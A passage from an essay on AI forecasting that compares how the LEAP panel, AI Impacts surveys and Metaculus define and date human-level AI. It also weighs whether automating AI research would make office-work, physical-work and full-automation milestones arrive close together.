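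The last step is to account for differences in method. LEAP reports the median panelist's answer and AI Impacts has usually reported an average, but Adamczewski found that this choice hardly affects the 50 percent year for HLMI. The question format matters more. LEAP asked for the year in which panelists expected agreement, as a fixed-probabilities question does. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities questions alone gave a date seven years earlier than the pooled one, so matching the formats would probably make AI Impacts' date earlier.

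Some of these corrections would make AI Impacts' date earlier and others would make it later, but each is too rough to justify replacing 2042 with another year. The correction to LEAP's date is firmer. The two surveys put even odds on human-level AI somewhere between 2042 and 2058, under demanding but different definitions. The earlier date is for AI that can do every task, including physical ones, and the later date is for a panel agreeing that AI has reached human level at desk work.

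If "human workers" includes the best ones, the definitions imply that AI Impacts' respondents should have given at least a 50 percent chance that AI would have the abilities in LEAP's definition by 2042. LEAP's dates imply only about a 25 percent chance that the panel will have agreed by then that AGI has arrived. The definitions then cannot explain the gap, so either LEAP's experts are more sceptical about AI than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, or they expect many years to pass before colleagues accept that AGI has arrived. If "human workers" means average ones, neither conclusion follows.

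### Will the milestones arrive together?

A common reply is that these distinctions hardly matter, because AI that can do AI research will improve so fast that it meets every definition within a few years. Many researchers take this idea seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that all but two interview participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI may go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years, because even partial automation accelerates the next steps.

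Forecasters think a large acceleration is possible but unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. The estimate rose to 18 percent when forecasters assumed that AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts had already given a higher one.

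Even if AI progressed at three times the normal speed, making six years of progress in two, the definitions would not be interchangeable. Gruetzemacher's respondents put 25 years between 90 and 99 percent of tasks. If that gap reflects the amount of progress needed, tripling the speed would still leave about eight years. AI would have to progress 25 times as fast to shrink the gap to one year.

The idea that AI might pass several thresholds in quick succession is most plausible for office work, because Mertens and colleagues found that AI improves broadly across text-based tasks. Even some people who expect extremely fast progress think physical work could take longer. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, personally expects AI that matches or beats the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027. But he also says that companies would have to design better robots and then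 manufacture billions of them to replace physical labour at scale, according to the Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable*. Both steps would delay the replacement of workers, but only the first would delay full automation of labour (FAOL), which requires that the machines could be built.

Adoption has sometimes taken decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that American factories began to install electric power two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. Software can spread much faster than electric motors, though. LEAP's milestone also can't be reached until people change their minds, and Metaculus' tests can't be met until someone runs them or makes a credible claim.

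The published dates record what respondents believed when they answered, and most of them evidently did not expect the milestones to arrive close together. A reader therefore needs the definition to interpret their forecasts, even if the milestones do turn out to arrive close together. Asking an individual forecaster for dates for several milestones is an easy way to check how much the definition matters. If someone puts the automated coder, LEAP's AGI and FAOL within a year of one another, any of the three dates gives a fair idea of what that person expects.
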